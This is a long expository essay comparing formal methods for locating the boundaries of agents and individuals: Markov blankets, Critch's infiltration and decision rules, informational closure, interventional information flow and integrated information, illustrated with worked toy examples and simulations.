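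Scott Garrabrant, who also writes about agents, objected in a comment that the boundary may not split neatly into active and sensory parts. He suggested defining the active part as the smallest part of the boundary that carries everything flowing out of the interior, and the sensory part as the smallest that carries everything flowing in from the environment, and letting the two overlap. For example, a hand feels a table and pushes it with the same skin. Critch replied that one could still assign each feature to whichever side controls it more. That gives a definite answer, but if both sides control a feature about equally, a small measurement error could change the assignment.

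### A leak measured in bits

The smallest useful example has an environment, a sensor and an interior, each with two states. The environment is a fair coin, tossed again at every step. The sensor copies the environment, and one step later the interior copies the sensor. With probability 0.2, however, the interior copies the environment directly instead. The boundary has no active side.

To find the infiltration, suppose an observer knows the sensor's present state and wants to predict the interior's next one. The interior will differ from the sensor only if the leak occurs (probability 0.2) and the coin differs from the sensor (probability 0.5). If she guesses that the interior will match the sensor, she will be wrong one time in ten, so her uncertainty is the entropy of a 0.1/0.9 split, or 0.469 bits.

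Now suppose she can see the environment too. Half the time it agrees with the sensor, and she knows the interior's next state. The other half of the time they disagree, and the interior follows the environment with probability 0.2, which leaves her with 0.722 bits of uncertainty. Her average uncertainty is therefore 0.361 bits. The infiltration is the difference, 0.469 − 0.361 = 0.108 bits a step.

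For a leak of probability q, the formula is H(q/2) − ½H(q), where H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q.

| Probability of the leak | Infiltration, bits per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.108 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 1 |

Exfiltration is zero throughout, because the interior affects nothing outside itself.

The size of the 0.108-bit leak can be judged against how much information enters through the sensor. The sensor's present state gives 0.531 bits about the interior's next state, so the leak accounts for 17 per cent of everything that reaches the interior. This proportion is easier to compare between systems than a raw number of bits, although it doesn't show how much leakage is acceptable. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025), a LessWrong post about finding agents in raw data, argues that every real boundary leaks, and that the only true one in physics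 is the light cone, the limit on how far any signal can have travelled. In *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, Possati (2025) replaces the yes-or-no question with a number between 0 and 1 at each point in space, which measures how well a local blanket there would separate inside from outside.

In the same example, the environment and the interior's next state share only 0.029 bits without conditioning on the sensor, so a researcher who compared just those two would miss most of the leak.

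Recording the system too infrequently causes the opposite error. Suppose the leak is completely sealed, but the system is recorded only at every second step. The interior now matches the environment's state at the previous reading, and the sensor state that carried the information is missing from the record because it fell between readings. The measured infiltration is 1 bit, the highest possible value, even though the boundary has no leak. Someone who observed a bacterium once an hour would make this mistake constantly.

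An environment that rarely changes has the reverse effect and hides leaks. If the coin stays the same from one step to the next 99 times in 100, the environment almost always matches the sensor, so copying one is nearly the same as copying the other. The infiltration from a leak of probability 0.2 then drops to 0.014 bits. If the coin never changed, the infiltration would be zero for a leak of any size. As with the fire alarm that seldom rings, we can't learn from observation alone what would happen in conditions that seldom occur.

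### The decision rule, and two paramecia

The last part of Critch's definition uses a *decision rule*, which takes the present state of the interior, the active side and the sensory side, and gives probabilities for the next state of the interior and the active side. The rule leaves out the environment because a system can only decide using what has already reached it. Critch then measures how badly the rule describes what the system does. One measure he suggests is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which appeared earlier in the measure of causal strength.

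A rule that ignores the environment can't be perfect if the environment affects the interior directly. In the leaky example, the best rule gives a probability of 0.9 that the interior will next match the sensor. Its average error is 0.108 bits, the same as the infiltration. With the Kullback–Leibler measure, infiltration at a given step always equals the best rule's average error.

A rule may also fit at first and later stop fitting, perhaps because the system has fallen apart. Critch therefore requires the rule to fit well over time. For that to happen, the boundary must stay mostly intact, and the system's own choices must not destroy the conditions under which the rule describes it. For example, a bacterium's rule would soon stop applying if it led the bacterium to swim into bleach and die. Critch also defines a matching *situation rule* for the environment, which predicts the environment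 and the sensory side of the boundary without using information about the interior. If this rule keeps fitting, the environment is hospitable enough for the system to continue existing there.

The rule also lets Critch separate crossing a boundary from violating it. He imagines Alex and Bailey, two paramecia (single-celled organisms that sometimes exchange DNA). Alex's decision rule includes opening up to Bailey under certain conditions. If Bailey's rule also leads Bailey to open up, and both rules keep working, DNA crosses both boundaries without violating either.

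Infiltration alone could not make this distinction, because it measures only how many bits get in, regardless of how. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), Lakin's summary of Critch's post, defines a violation simply as infiltration across a human being's blanket. Taken literally, this would make a surgeon who operates with the patient's consent as much a violator as an attacker with a knife. Critch's version handles this case better, but applying it requires knowing the rule before judging the crossing. A virus is a harder case. It may enter a cell by binding to the cell's own receptors, so up to that point the cell is behaving as usual. The entry clearly counts as a violation only later, when the virus has taken over and the old rule no longer describes the cell.

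### Agents that move

In November 2023 the alignment researcher Abram Demski published an argument by Sam Eisenstat that blankets can't mark the boundaries of agents. It starts from a model of the world at the level of physics, in which each variable describes what is happening in one small region of space at one moment. A blanket is a set of these variables. If an agent sits still or moves along a path known in advance, we can form its blanket from the variables for the regions around it at each moment.

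Suppose the agent in the model is a grasshopper that hops left or right depending on what it senses. If the blanket encloses only the regions on the left, it encloses empty grass whenever the grasshopper hops right. If the blanket encloses the regions on both sides, it always contains the grasshopper, but also a lot of the grass around it. So no fixed set of regions always contains all of the grasshopper and nothing else.

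Whether a set of variables is a blanket depends on the probabilities of all the possible outcomes, not on which one occurs, so waiting to see which way the grasshopper goes doesn't help. Once every value is known, any set counts as a blanket, because no variable can add information about another.

We can calculate how much information a fixed boundary loses. Suppose the grasshopper is hungry or full with equal probability, stays that way, and hops to one of two tufts of grass based on a fair coin toss. A record of only the left tuft contains, on average, half a bit of information about whether the grasshopper is hungry. A record of both tufts contains the full bit, but half of what it records is grass. The variable "state of the grasshopper, wherever it is" contains the full bit and nothing else.

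This last variable is also the obvious solution, but Demski thought that it assumed the answer. Anyone who builds a model with a variable for the grasshopper must already have worked out what the grasshopper is, so they don't need a Markov blanket to find it.

Wentworth disagreed because he thought the argument defeats only *structural* blankets, which are sets of dots that cut the original graph in two. The general definition needs only some quantity that makes the inside and the outside independent, and that quantity can be any function of the underlying variables. The temperature at the surface of the grasshopper's body qualifies, even though it depends on different regions of space at different times. He admitted he had no full answer for how to handle quantities that follow a moving thing, but still thought blankets were the right building block.

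Demski accepted much of this. He changed the title of his post to say that the claim holds unless the blankets are "non-causal", and added that the argument had wrongly assumed that a blanket must fit neatly onto a causal model. In the discussion he pointed out that a person may know that skin temperature, lighting and so on together form a blanket without knowing where the skin is, which weakens his own charge of circularity.

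Critch's definition may already have allowed for this. One commenter noted that Critch defines the boundary as a function of the state of the whole world, and such a function can pick out different regions in different states. Demski suspected that this was equivalent to Wentworth's reply.

Nobody in the exchange settled how to recover the direction of cause and effect. The arrows of a causal graph show what counts as input and what as output, but a quantity such as "the temperature at the grasshopper's surface" is not a node in the physical graph and has no arrows. It is also unclear what setting that temperature by hand would mean. An experimenter could warm the air around the grasshopper or the grasshopper's blood, and the two might have different effects. Independence is the same in both directions, so without arrows nothing distinguishes perceiving from acting. Another suggestion in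 the comments was to build a second, coarser causal model with its own arrows, and require every intervention in it to correspond to interventions in the physical one. This seems the most promising repair, but someone would still have to find the coarser model.

Allowing any function also makes the search much larger. There are 1,024 ways to sort five on-off switches into interior, active side, sensory side and environment. But there are more than four billion yes-or-no questions about the five switches, and each is a possible variable for the boundary.

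### Searching for blankets in data

For this reason nobody searches by brute force. Beck and Ramstead complain that until recently few people searched at all. Most researchers working on the free energy principle assume that a blanket exists and specify in advance where it is. The earlier methods for finding a blanket in data relied on snapshots and gave each component a permanent role, so they didn't suit flames or animals, which keep replacing their matter.

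Their own method lets the roles change. It starts from recordings of many small elements, such as the positions of particles, and gives each element a label at every moment: interior, boundary or environment. Alongside the labels, it fits a small number of large-scale variables for each of the three parts. The equations that govern these variables are

ds/dt = f_s(s, b) + noise
db/dt = f_b(s, b, z) + noise
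dz/dt = f_z(b, z) + noise

where s is the environment, b the boundary and z the interior. The interior doesn't appear in the equation for the environment, or the environment in the equation for the interior, so any solution has a blanket in the wiring sense.

The estimates of the labels and the equations depend on each other, so the algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between estimating how likely each label is under the current equations and re-estimating the equations under those labels. This method is called variational Bayesian expectation maximization. It scores simple explanations above complicated ones, which favours divisions of the data that make the large-scale behaviour easy to describe.

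Beck and Ramstead tried it on four simulated systems:

- Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a row of hanging steel balls passes a knock from one end to the other
- a burning fuse
- the Lorenz attractor, a set of three equations whose solution keeps switching unpredictably between two loops
- a cell

The algorithm reportedly labelled the components correctly in each case. The fuse is the most interesting case for the dispute about motion. Each piece of it is first unburnt, then in flames, then ash, so no fixed set of pieces makes up the flame, and an algorithm with permanent labels could not identify it.

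This is good evidence that software can find a boundary that moves through matter, at least in a simple simulation, but it is weaker evidence about agents. A fuse burns along a fixed path, whereas Eisenstat's grasshopper chooses its path based on what it senses. The standard of success is also fairly loose, because one of Beck and Ramstead's two aims was for the results to largely match human intuition about what the objects are. That is reasonable for a first trial, but it offers little guidance where people's intuitions conflict, as they do about ant colonies.

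Once they have a boundary, Beck and Ramstead use it to classify what is inside. Two objects are of the same type if their boundaries behave in the same way over time, whatever the interiors are made of. If someone replaced the whole interior of a cell with different machinery but the surface behaved as before, the cell would still be of the same type. They note that the type also depends on the surroundings, because a boundary's behaviour reflects both what the environment does to it and what the object does in return.

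### The stone

None of these methods can show whether the thing inside the boundary is an agent. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) calls anything with a Markov blanket a "particle", including planets and human beings. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* gives the example of a rock, whose boundary is reasonably clear and usually lasts much longer than that of any living thing.

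A stone on a hillside does well on almost every test so far. Sun and frost affect its core only through its outer layer, so if you had a full record of that layer's temperature, a record of the weather would barely improve your estimate of the core's temperature. Infiltration is close to zero. The stone's parts are bound strongly to each other and only weakly to the soil.

Even Critch's requirement of a decision rule does not exclude a stone. He allows any rule of the right form, and says that a good fit shows only how well the rule predicts the system, not how well the system chooses. The rule "stay as you are, and pass heat from warmer parts to cooler ones" predicts a stone's behavior very well, and following it leaves the stone in a state where the same rule will keep predicting well for thousands of years. Critch avoids the word "agent" in his definition because, he says, living systems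 are often not very agentic.

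## Measuring how far a system determines its own future

A weathervane has a clear boundary, but where it points next depends almost entirely on the wind. The next test is meant to rule out systems like this, which mostly follow their surroundings. It measures how well we can predict a system's next state from its present state, and how much knowing the environment as well improves the prediction.

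Krakauer and colleagues designed the test to find biological individuals without assuming that they have membranes, genes or offspring. They imagine visitors to a distant planet who have to pick out its living things from measurements, with little idea of what life there is like. They propose that an individual carries information from its own past into its future. On this view, individuality is a matter of degree, and one individual can be part of another.

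### Two ways of splitting the same bits

Let S be the present state of the candidate, including its boundary, S′ its next state, and E the present state of its environment. There are three basic quantities:

A* = I(S′; S)
nC = I(S′; E | S)
A = I(S′; S | E)

The first measure is *self-prediction*, the number of bits that the system's present state gives about its next one. The second is *non-closure*, the number of bits that the environment adds about the system's next state for someone who already knows its present state. If non-closure is zero, the system is *informationally closed*. The third, which comes from a 2008 paper on autonomy by Nils Bertschinger and others, is the number of bits that the system's present state adds about its next one for someone who already knows the environment.

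Suppose an observer wants to predict S′ and will eventually learn both S and E. The total she learns about S′ doesn't depend on which she looks at first:

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S)
I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E)

The two right-hand sides must therefore be equal, which gives

A* + nC = A + I(S′; E)

and so A* − A = I(S′; E) − nC. This difference is large if the environment is a good guide to the system's next state but adds little to what the system's own state already shows. In their 2014 preprint, Krakauer and colleagues called it *non-trivial informational closure*.

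Non-closure resembles Critch's infiltration, but it also counts what comes in through the senses. Light falling on an eye adds to non-closure unless an observer could have predicted from the animal's present state what the eye would see. The same light doesn't count as infiltration, because infiltration leaves out the next state of the sensory side.

### Four one-bit systems

In the simplest cases, the system and the environment each have two equally likely states.

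| System | A* | nC | A | I(S′; E) | A* − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pebble: keeps its bit, whatever the environment does | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weathervane: copies a random environment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp: combines its own bit with a random one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Map: keeps a bit that the environment always matches | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A pebble lies with either its white or its grey side up, and nobody moves it. Its present state determines its next state, so knowing the weather as well doesn't improve the prediction.

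The weathervane points east or west depending on the latest wind, which changes at random. Its present direction does not help predict its next one.

A lamp has a button that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on, and a coin toss decides whether someone presses it. The lamp's current state and the button press together determine whether the lamp will be on (logicians call this combination an exclusive-or), but neither gives any information about that alone. Self-prediction is therefore zero, even though the lamp's own state makes a difference every time.

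The map correctly shows whether there is a bridge over a certain river, and neither the map nor the river changes. Looking at either one today is enough to know what the map will show tomorrow, so A* is 1 but A is 0.

In the 2020 journal version, Krakauer and colleagues divide the information about S′ into four parts: what only the system provides, what only the environment provides, what both provide, and what only the two combined provide. Each of the four toy systems has just one of these parts. Self-prediction is the first part plus the shared part, while A is the first part plus the combined part. Most real systems would have a mixture, and researchers disagree about how to calculate the parts, but A*, nC and A don't depend on which method is used.

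The journal version also includes a noisy model of one system and one environment, each with two states. Its formulas show that self-prediction can mislead. Suppose the system ignores its own state and copies the environment correctly 98 per cent of the time. If the environment is random, self-prediction is 0 and non-closure is 0.86 bits. If the environment stays the same 98 per cent of the time, self-prediction rises to 0.68 bits and non-closure falls to 0.18. Krakauer and colleagues describe such a change as the system internalising the flow of information, but the system works exactly as before and only the environment has become steadier. A is zero in both cases, which is a reason to report it alongside A*.

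Reporting A only partly solves the problem, because the map would get the same scores if someone threw it away every night and drew a new one from the riverbank. Bourrat objects in *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality* that the measures capture association rather than causation. Telling a stored map from a redrawn one does indeed require an intervention.

### What changed between 2014 and 2020

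The journal version kept the formulas but renamed all four quantities.

| Quantity | 2014 preprint | 2020 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| A* | autonomy | organismal individuality |
| A | an alternative form of autonomy | colonial individuality |
| nC | non-closure | environmental determination |
| A* − A | non-trivial informational closure | environmental coding |

Some interpretations also changed. In the preprint, high non-closure was a sign that the researcher had chosen the wrong unit. In the journal version, it can mark a third kind of individual, such as a vortex sustained by temperature differences in a fluid.

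The preprint also recommended A* − A for communities of organisms, on the grounds that it would be high when a community and its environment act together. The formula gives the opposite result, scoring the lamp, the purest case of such a combination, at −1. The journal version instead uses A for colonies, which gives the lamp a score of 1.

### Growing a boundary one variable at a time

So far, someone has chosen the system in advance. To find a boundary, a researcher would have to compare different choices of system. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* counts 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment, or more than a million for 20 variables.

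Krakauer and colleagues suggest starting with a small system and moving variables into it from the environment. If self-prediction rises and non-closure falls, the new variable probably belongs in the system. If self-prediction doesn't rise, the variable is unnecessary. They expect that adding an animal's metabolism to its motor system would improve self-prediction, but adding another animal's limbs would not.

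Call the new variable D and the rest of the environment R. Then

new nC = old nC − I(S′; D | S) + I(D′; R | S, D, S′)

The first correction removes D's influence on the old system, because that influence is now internal. The second adds any influence of the remaining environment on D that isn't already evident from the rest of the enlarged system.

The procedure works well on two parts that swap a bit at every step. Either part alone has a self-prediction of 0 and a non-closure of 1, because its next bit is the one its partner has now. Together they have a self-prediction of 2 and a non-closure of 0. Adding a coin tossed at every step leaves self-prediction at 2, so the procedure correctly leaves the coin out.

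A record of just one of the swapping parts is enough to show that something outside it affects it. The part's next state always equals its previous state, but its present state doesn't help predict the next one. Krakauer and colleagues prove that the past of an informationally closed system adds nothing to prediction once its present state is known. If the past does help, something outside is influencing the system, even if nobody has measured it. A system whose past doesn't help isn't necessarily closed, as the weathervane shows.

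Adding one variable at a time can also miss variables that are only predictive in combination. If a system's next state depends on whether two outside coins match, neither coin alone helps predict that state, so the procedure would leave out both.

### Why self-prediction alone fails

A more serious problem is that self-prediction never falls as the system grows:

new A* = old A* + I(D′; S | S′) + I(S′, D′; D | S)

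Neither added term can be negative, so a researcher who simply maximises self-prediction can keep adding variables until the system is the whole world. Switching to A doesn't help, because A also never falls as variables are added.

We can illustrate this by comparing the pebble with the small example from earlier, in which a sensor copies a fresh coin flip, the interior copies the sensor, and the leak is closed.

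| Candidate | A* | nC | A* per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Interior and sensor | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Interior, sensor and coin | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| All four | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Pebble alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The interior and sensor together are the nearest thing here to an organism, but they don't stand out in any column. Self-prediction is highest for all four variables together, even though the pebble has nothing to do with the rest. If we added a variable only when it also reduced non-closure, we would exclude the pebble but still include the coin. Adding the coin raises self-prediction from 1 to 2 and reduces non-closure from 1 to 0, so by both measures it looks like a missing part of the system. The same would happen with anything that a creature senses but can't predict. This is a problem for a test of agents, because agents need to respond to unexpected events.

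Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't find exact boundaries, and say that a researcher would need to add a penalty for size, but they don't propose a particular one. The simplest penalty is to divide by the number of variables, but then the pebble alone scores highest, even though it does nothing. They also recognise that a system with zero non-closure is completely insensitive to its environment and so not really adaptive.

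The pebble's score depends on which cases the researcher includes. *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) notes that a system that always ends up in the same state has zero mutual information between its past and future, because there is no uncertainty to remove. A pebble that has always lain white side up therefore scores 0. It scores 1 only if the researcher treats it as one of many pebbles, half of which lie grey side up.

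This is a problem for measuring living things, which often keep important quantities constant. If someone's body temperature were 37 degrees at every reading, its self-prediction would be zero, while a stone whose temperature drifted slowly from day to day would score high. Yet Krakauer and colleagues themselves think that correcting deviations in such quantities helps distinguish living things from other physical systems.

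Comparisons also depend on the time step. According to *Patterns that persist* (2021), the information shared between past and present equals the system's entropy at very short intervals. The system with the most varied states then scores highest, however little it does to maintain them.

The method also has difficulty with things that change their parts. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, a preprint that an AI system wrote under his direction, objects that the method cannot follow an individual through division or a complete turnover of its matter, because it compares the same fixed set of variables from one step to the next. Well-chosen variables, such as concentrations for a bacterium, can partly avoid this problem, at least until the bacterium divides.

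### Closure between levels

Researchers first used informational closure to measure an organism's autonomy from its environment, and later to study how a large-scale description of a system relates to its small-scale details (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024, *Software in the natural world*). When a computer adds two numbers, for example, the result depends on the numbers and not on the spin of the electrons in its transistors.

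Let X be the detailed process and Z a summary of it. The summary is informationally closed if

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

for futures of any length. In other words, someone who knows the history of Z can predict its future as well as someone who also knows all the details.

A system's boundary can be treated as a special case. If X is the system and its environment together, then a record of the system alone is a summary of X that leaves out the environment. The equation then requires that, once the system's history is known, the environment's history adds no information about the system's future. This is the same condition as zero non-closure, applied to whole histories instead of single states.

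Rosas and colleagues prove that informational closure is equivalent to their version of *causal closure*. To define it, they group together histories of Z that lead to the same predictions about Z, then group together histories of X that lead to the same predictions about Z. The summary Z is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one. In that case, one can change Z's future by changing Z, without worrying about the details of X. They add that this causal reading is guaranteed only if X includes everything relevant. Otherwise, the groups are only a best guess at the causes.

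They also prove that closure implies *computational closure*, which means roughly that the simplest model of the summary is a simplified version of the simplest model of the details. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) generalises this second result.

Pure noise passes the test too. Nothing in the past helps predict the toss of a fair coin, so the details can't improve on a record of past tosses alone. Rosas and colleagues address this by looking at the groups of histories. All histories of a fair coin lead to the same prediction, so they form a single group and any computation is trivial. This rules out the coin but not the pebble, which has two groups, one for each side, and never moves between them.

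Low non-closure is therefore better evidence that a system is independent of its surroundings than that it is an agent. An agent that learns from its surroundings must sometimes enter a state that nobody could have predicted from its previous one, as the interior and sensor do whenever the coin lands, so zero non-closure is the wrong target for it.

### Simulated ecosystems, but no real ones

The largest application so far is to a computer model of evolution. In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) studied whether groups of species can persist as units. They used the Tangled Nature model, in which each species has a genome of ten bits, giving 1,024 possible species. An individual's chance of reproducing depends on its species, which other species are present, and how crowded the ecosystem is. Offspring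 can mutate into a different species. At low mutation rates, a small set of species usually persists for a long time, until a disruptive mutant appears and a new set takes over.

For each mutation rate, Rajpal and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations. They used population sizes to calculate the self-prediction of groups of 1 to 15 species, then divided each result by the number of species in the group. If the species in a group were independent, this score would be the average of their individual scores. A score above that average means the species help predict one another's futures.

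| Mutation rate | Group size with the highest score |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 | 5 or 6 species |
| 0.04 | 3 species |
| 0.042 and 0.045 | 1 species |
| Above 0.05 | none, because no species persists |

In a control version, every species affected every other equally, and no group larger than two stood out. This suggests that the larger groups depend on which species affect which, not merely on species living together. Rajpal and colleagues also measured non-closure and found it to be a much weaker effect than self-prediction.

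These results show that dividing by size can favor a group size between a single species and the whole ecosystem. But the scores are averages over many groups, so they show the size at which a group tends to predict itself best, not which species belong in it. The analysis also reduces the environment to one number, the total population of all the other species, so a group's strong dependence on one of those species might not show up.

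The analysis would be hard to repeat on a real ecosystem. The mix of species in the model keeps changing, so Rajpal and colleagues estimated the probabilities for each generation by comparing thousands of parallel runs, but a real ecosystem has only one history. They say the methods need more work before they can be applied to real data.

Krakauer and colleagues tried their measures only on the two-state model and left the search algorithm for later. Rosas and colleagues also illustrate theirs with models, including random walks on networks and simulated neurons. Nobody appears to have shown that any of these measures can recover the boundaries of real organisms from recordings. A fair test would be to record many individually marked ants from two neighbouring colonies, remove the colony labels, and see whether the procedure sorts the ants correctly. Gordon's traffic counts would not work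 for this test because each count already belongs to a known colony.

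## Using interventions to separate one system from another

Even a complete recording can fail to show where a boundary lies, because systems with different causal connections can produce exactly the same data. To tell them apart, someone has to deliberately change one part and see what else changes.

### Two bits that always match

A coin toss sets two bits, Left and Right, to the same value, and afterwards they never change. This could be because both bits copy Left at every step, or because both copy Right. Someone who watched for a million steps couldn't tell which, because in either case both bits would stay at zero or both would stay at one.

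Now suppose both bits are 0 and an experimenter sets Left to 1.

| Wiring | Before (Left, Right) | Left set by hand | One step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copy Left | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Both copy Right | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

If both bits copy Left, the change spreads to Right and lasts. If both copy Right, it is gone after one step.

No measure calculated from the recordings can distinguish the two wirings. Left's self-prediction is 1 bit and its non-closure is 0 under both, so Left looks closed to outside influence even when its next state depends entirely on Right.

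### Information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, compare tracing information flow to tracking water in a river. Hydrologists add a dye that the river doesn't normally contain and see where it turns up. Similarly, an experimenter can set one variable at random, independently of everything else in the system, and measure how much information another variable then carries about the setting.

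Their measure, *information flow*, allows the experimenter to hold other variables fixed at the same time. The flow from X to Z with S held fixed is

Flow = Σ p(s) p(x | set s) p(z | set x, s) log₂ [ p(z | set x, s) / p̄(z | set s) ]

The sum runs over all values of s, x and z. "Set" marks a value the experimenter imposes, and p̄ is the average of p(z | set x, s) over the values that X would normally take once S is set. If Z responds the same way to every setting of X, the fraction is always 1 and the flow is zero.

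For the matching bits, let X be Left now, Z be Left one step later, and S be Right now. If both bits copy Left, setting Left determines its next value. Averaged over the two settings, each next value has probability 0.5, so the flow is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. If both bits copy Right, the flow is 0. The conditional mutual information, calculated from recordings, is 0 in both cases.

In a similar example from Ay and Polani, two bits start with opposite values and both flip at every step, either because each copies the other or because each inverts itself and ignores the other. Transfer entropy is zero in both cases. But the information flow from one bit to the other, with the receiving bit's own past held fixed, is 1 bit if they copy each other and 0 if they invert themselves. The bits are parts of one system if they copy each other; otherwise they are two systems that happened to start with opposite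 values.

Interventions can also reveal how a system would behave in a situation that never arises. Suppose two messengers, Ann and Ben, always bring the same fair bit to a clerk. One clerk writes down Ann's message. Another does so only if Ben's message matches it, and otherwise writes down the result of a coin toss. Since Ann and Ben never disagree, the two clerks' records are identical. If an experimenter sets the messages independently, the flow from Ann's message to the record, with Ben's message held fixed, is 1 bit for the first clerk and 0.31 bits for the second.

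Holding a variable fixed can increase the flow as well as reduce it. Suppose a bit from the environment enters a system by two routes, and an alarm inside goes off only if the routes deliver different values. The routes always deliver the same value, so changing the environment has no effect on the alarm, and the flow is 0. If the experimenter holds one route fixed, the flow through the other is 1 bit. Someone who tested a boundary only by changing the environment would miss two routes whose effects cancel out.

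The comparison with a river is limited because flows of information, unlike flows of water, do not add up. A little dye is enough to estimate a river's whole flow, but a small disturbance may show that a connection exists without showing how much information it normally carries.

### Drawing a border by cutting

To use information flow, an experimenter must first choose which sets of variables to test. *Integrated information theory* includes a rule for choosing them. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed it as a theory of consciousness, but researchers can use its method for finding borders without accepting what it claims about consciousness. Marshall, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems*, applied the method as follows:

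1. Choose a candidate set of elements, and hold everything outside it in its present state.
2. Put the elements into every possible state by hand, and record what they do next. Use this to work out how each group of elements, in its present state, limits what the candidate could have been doing one step earlier and could do one step later. Count only groups whose joint limits would be lost if the group were split.
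3. Cut the candidate in two by removing the influence of one part on the rest. Try every such cut, and find the one that changes the results of step 2 the least.
4. Call the size of that change Φ (the Greek letter phi).
5. Repeat this for every candidate, and look for the candidates where Φ peaks.

As a formula,

Φ = min over cuts of D(C, C_cut)

where C is the collection of limits found in step 2, C_cut is what remains of it after the cut, and D measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. In its strict form, the theory keeps only the candidate with the highest Φ and excludes every candidate that overlaps with it.

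The full calculation is long even for a few elements, but a simplified version that counts only the bits lost shows the idea. If two bits copy each other, cutting the arrow from either one leaves the other's next state equally likely to be 0 or 1, which loses 1 bit. Every cut loses information, so the pair is a whole. If each bit instead inverts itself, a cut between them loses no information.

This approach avoids a problem with self-prediction, which never falls as a candidate grows. Adding a pebble to the pair of copying bits drops the score from 1 to 0, because a cut between the pebble and the pair changes nothing. Adding a coin that the pair can sense has the same result, because the pair has no effect on the coin.

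The rule also excludes any sensor that receives nothing back from the rest of the system and any motor that sends nothing back to it. Critch's definition, by contrast, includes the sensory and active sides in the living system.

### A yeast model and simulated creatures

Marshall and colleagues tried the method on a model of cell division in fission yeast. The model has nine proteins, each either present or absent, and steps through the same sequence of states as the real cell cycle. One protein, SK, affects other proteins but is not affected by them, so it falls outside the border. The remaining eight proteins can be combined into 255 candidate systems.

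With the model in its final resting state, only five candidates had a Φ above zero. Three of these were local maxima, meaning they scored higher than similar candidates: all eight proteins together (0.431), a group of three (0.090), and a group of six (0.001). The eight proteins also formed a whole in every other state of the normal sequence for which Φ could be defined.

Marshall and colleagues then tested a version of the model with only the connections needed to reproduce the same sequence. Its Φ was 0, partly because two of the proteins no longer affected any others. The two models go through the same cycle, so no one could tell from a recording of it that only one of them is integrated. But the original model covers only a small part of a yeast cell. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether, in a fuller model, the cell membrane would fall inside the border or count as a favourable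 background condition.

Some of the same researchers applied the method to *animats*, simulated creatures controlled by small networks of logic gates. In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) evolved animats that had to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. Those that adapted to harder versions of the task, which required more memory, developed networks with higher Φ. According to *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change* (Albantakis and Tononi, 2015), animats with high Φ did better than those with modular or one-way networks because they could fit more mechanisms into the same number of nodes and connections.

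The animat in *A macro agent and its actions* has a higher Φ when described in larger units than in its smallest elements. The rule is to keep the description with the highest Φ, so the border should be drawn using the larger units.

These studies show that integration can help a creature in some tasks, but this is only indirect evidence that the border is in the right place. We also can't infer internal structure from good performance. In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (2021), Albantakis evolved agents with quite different networks that succeeded at the same navigation task.

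### A border that moves

A major difficulty in measuring autonomy, according to *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018), is that an agent has to be distinct from its environment while constantly interacting with it. Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia (2018) studied this difficulty in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, using a system with only three units: a sensor S, a motor M and an environment E. Each unit is either +1 or −1. The environment affects the sensor, the sensor affects the motor, and the motor affects both the environment and the sensor.

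The researchers varied J, the strength of the connection from the motor back to the sensor. The sensor's next state is +1 with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2h)), where h = 0.25 S + E + J M

Suppose S is +1 and M is −1. At J = 1.1, the sensor has a 57 per cent chance of being +1 next if the environment is +1, and a 2 per cent chance if it is −1. At J = 3, those chances fall to 3 per cent and 0.06 per cent, because the motor's influence is so strong that the environment hardly matters.

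The border moves as J changes. When J is small, Φ is highest for all three units together, so no separate agent stands out. When J is large, Φ is highest for the sensor and motor alone. Near J = 1.1, the maximum switches between these two groups as the system changes state, although the wiring stays the same.

Aguilera and colleagues suggest that this switching is a sign of agency, because it could mean that the agent is opening and closing its connection with the environment. They measure it with

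score = ⟨|Δ|⟩ − |⟨Δ⟩|

where Δ is the Φ of the sensor and motor minus the Φ of all three units, and the angle brackets denote an average over time. If Δ is always 0.1, the score is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. If it is 0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half, the score is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1.

They then evolved agents to stay in whichever of two squares was lit. The light switched squares at random, on average once every 32 steps. For each of 36 strengths of connection with the environment, they bred 100 agents for 5,000 generations and scored the best 20. At most strengths, most of these agents scored zero. The main exception was near a strength of 1, where the researchers think the task was possible but not trivial. The score is a doubtful test of agency, since many of the agents best at finding the light scored zero. The moving border is a more useful result, because it shows that a boundary can depend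 on a system's state as well as its wiring.

### Cost, choice of measure and exclusion

As with self-prediction, the number of candidates doubles with each added element, but here the researcher also has to try every cut of every candidate. Forty elements form more than a trillion candidates, and the largest can be cut in more than a trillion ways. The method also needs data from many interventions, or a model already established by experiment.

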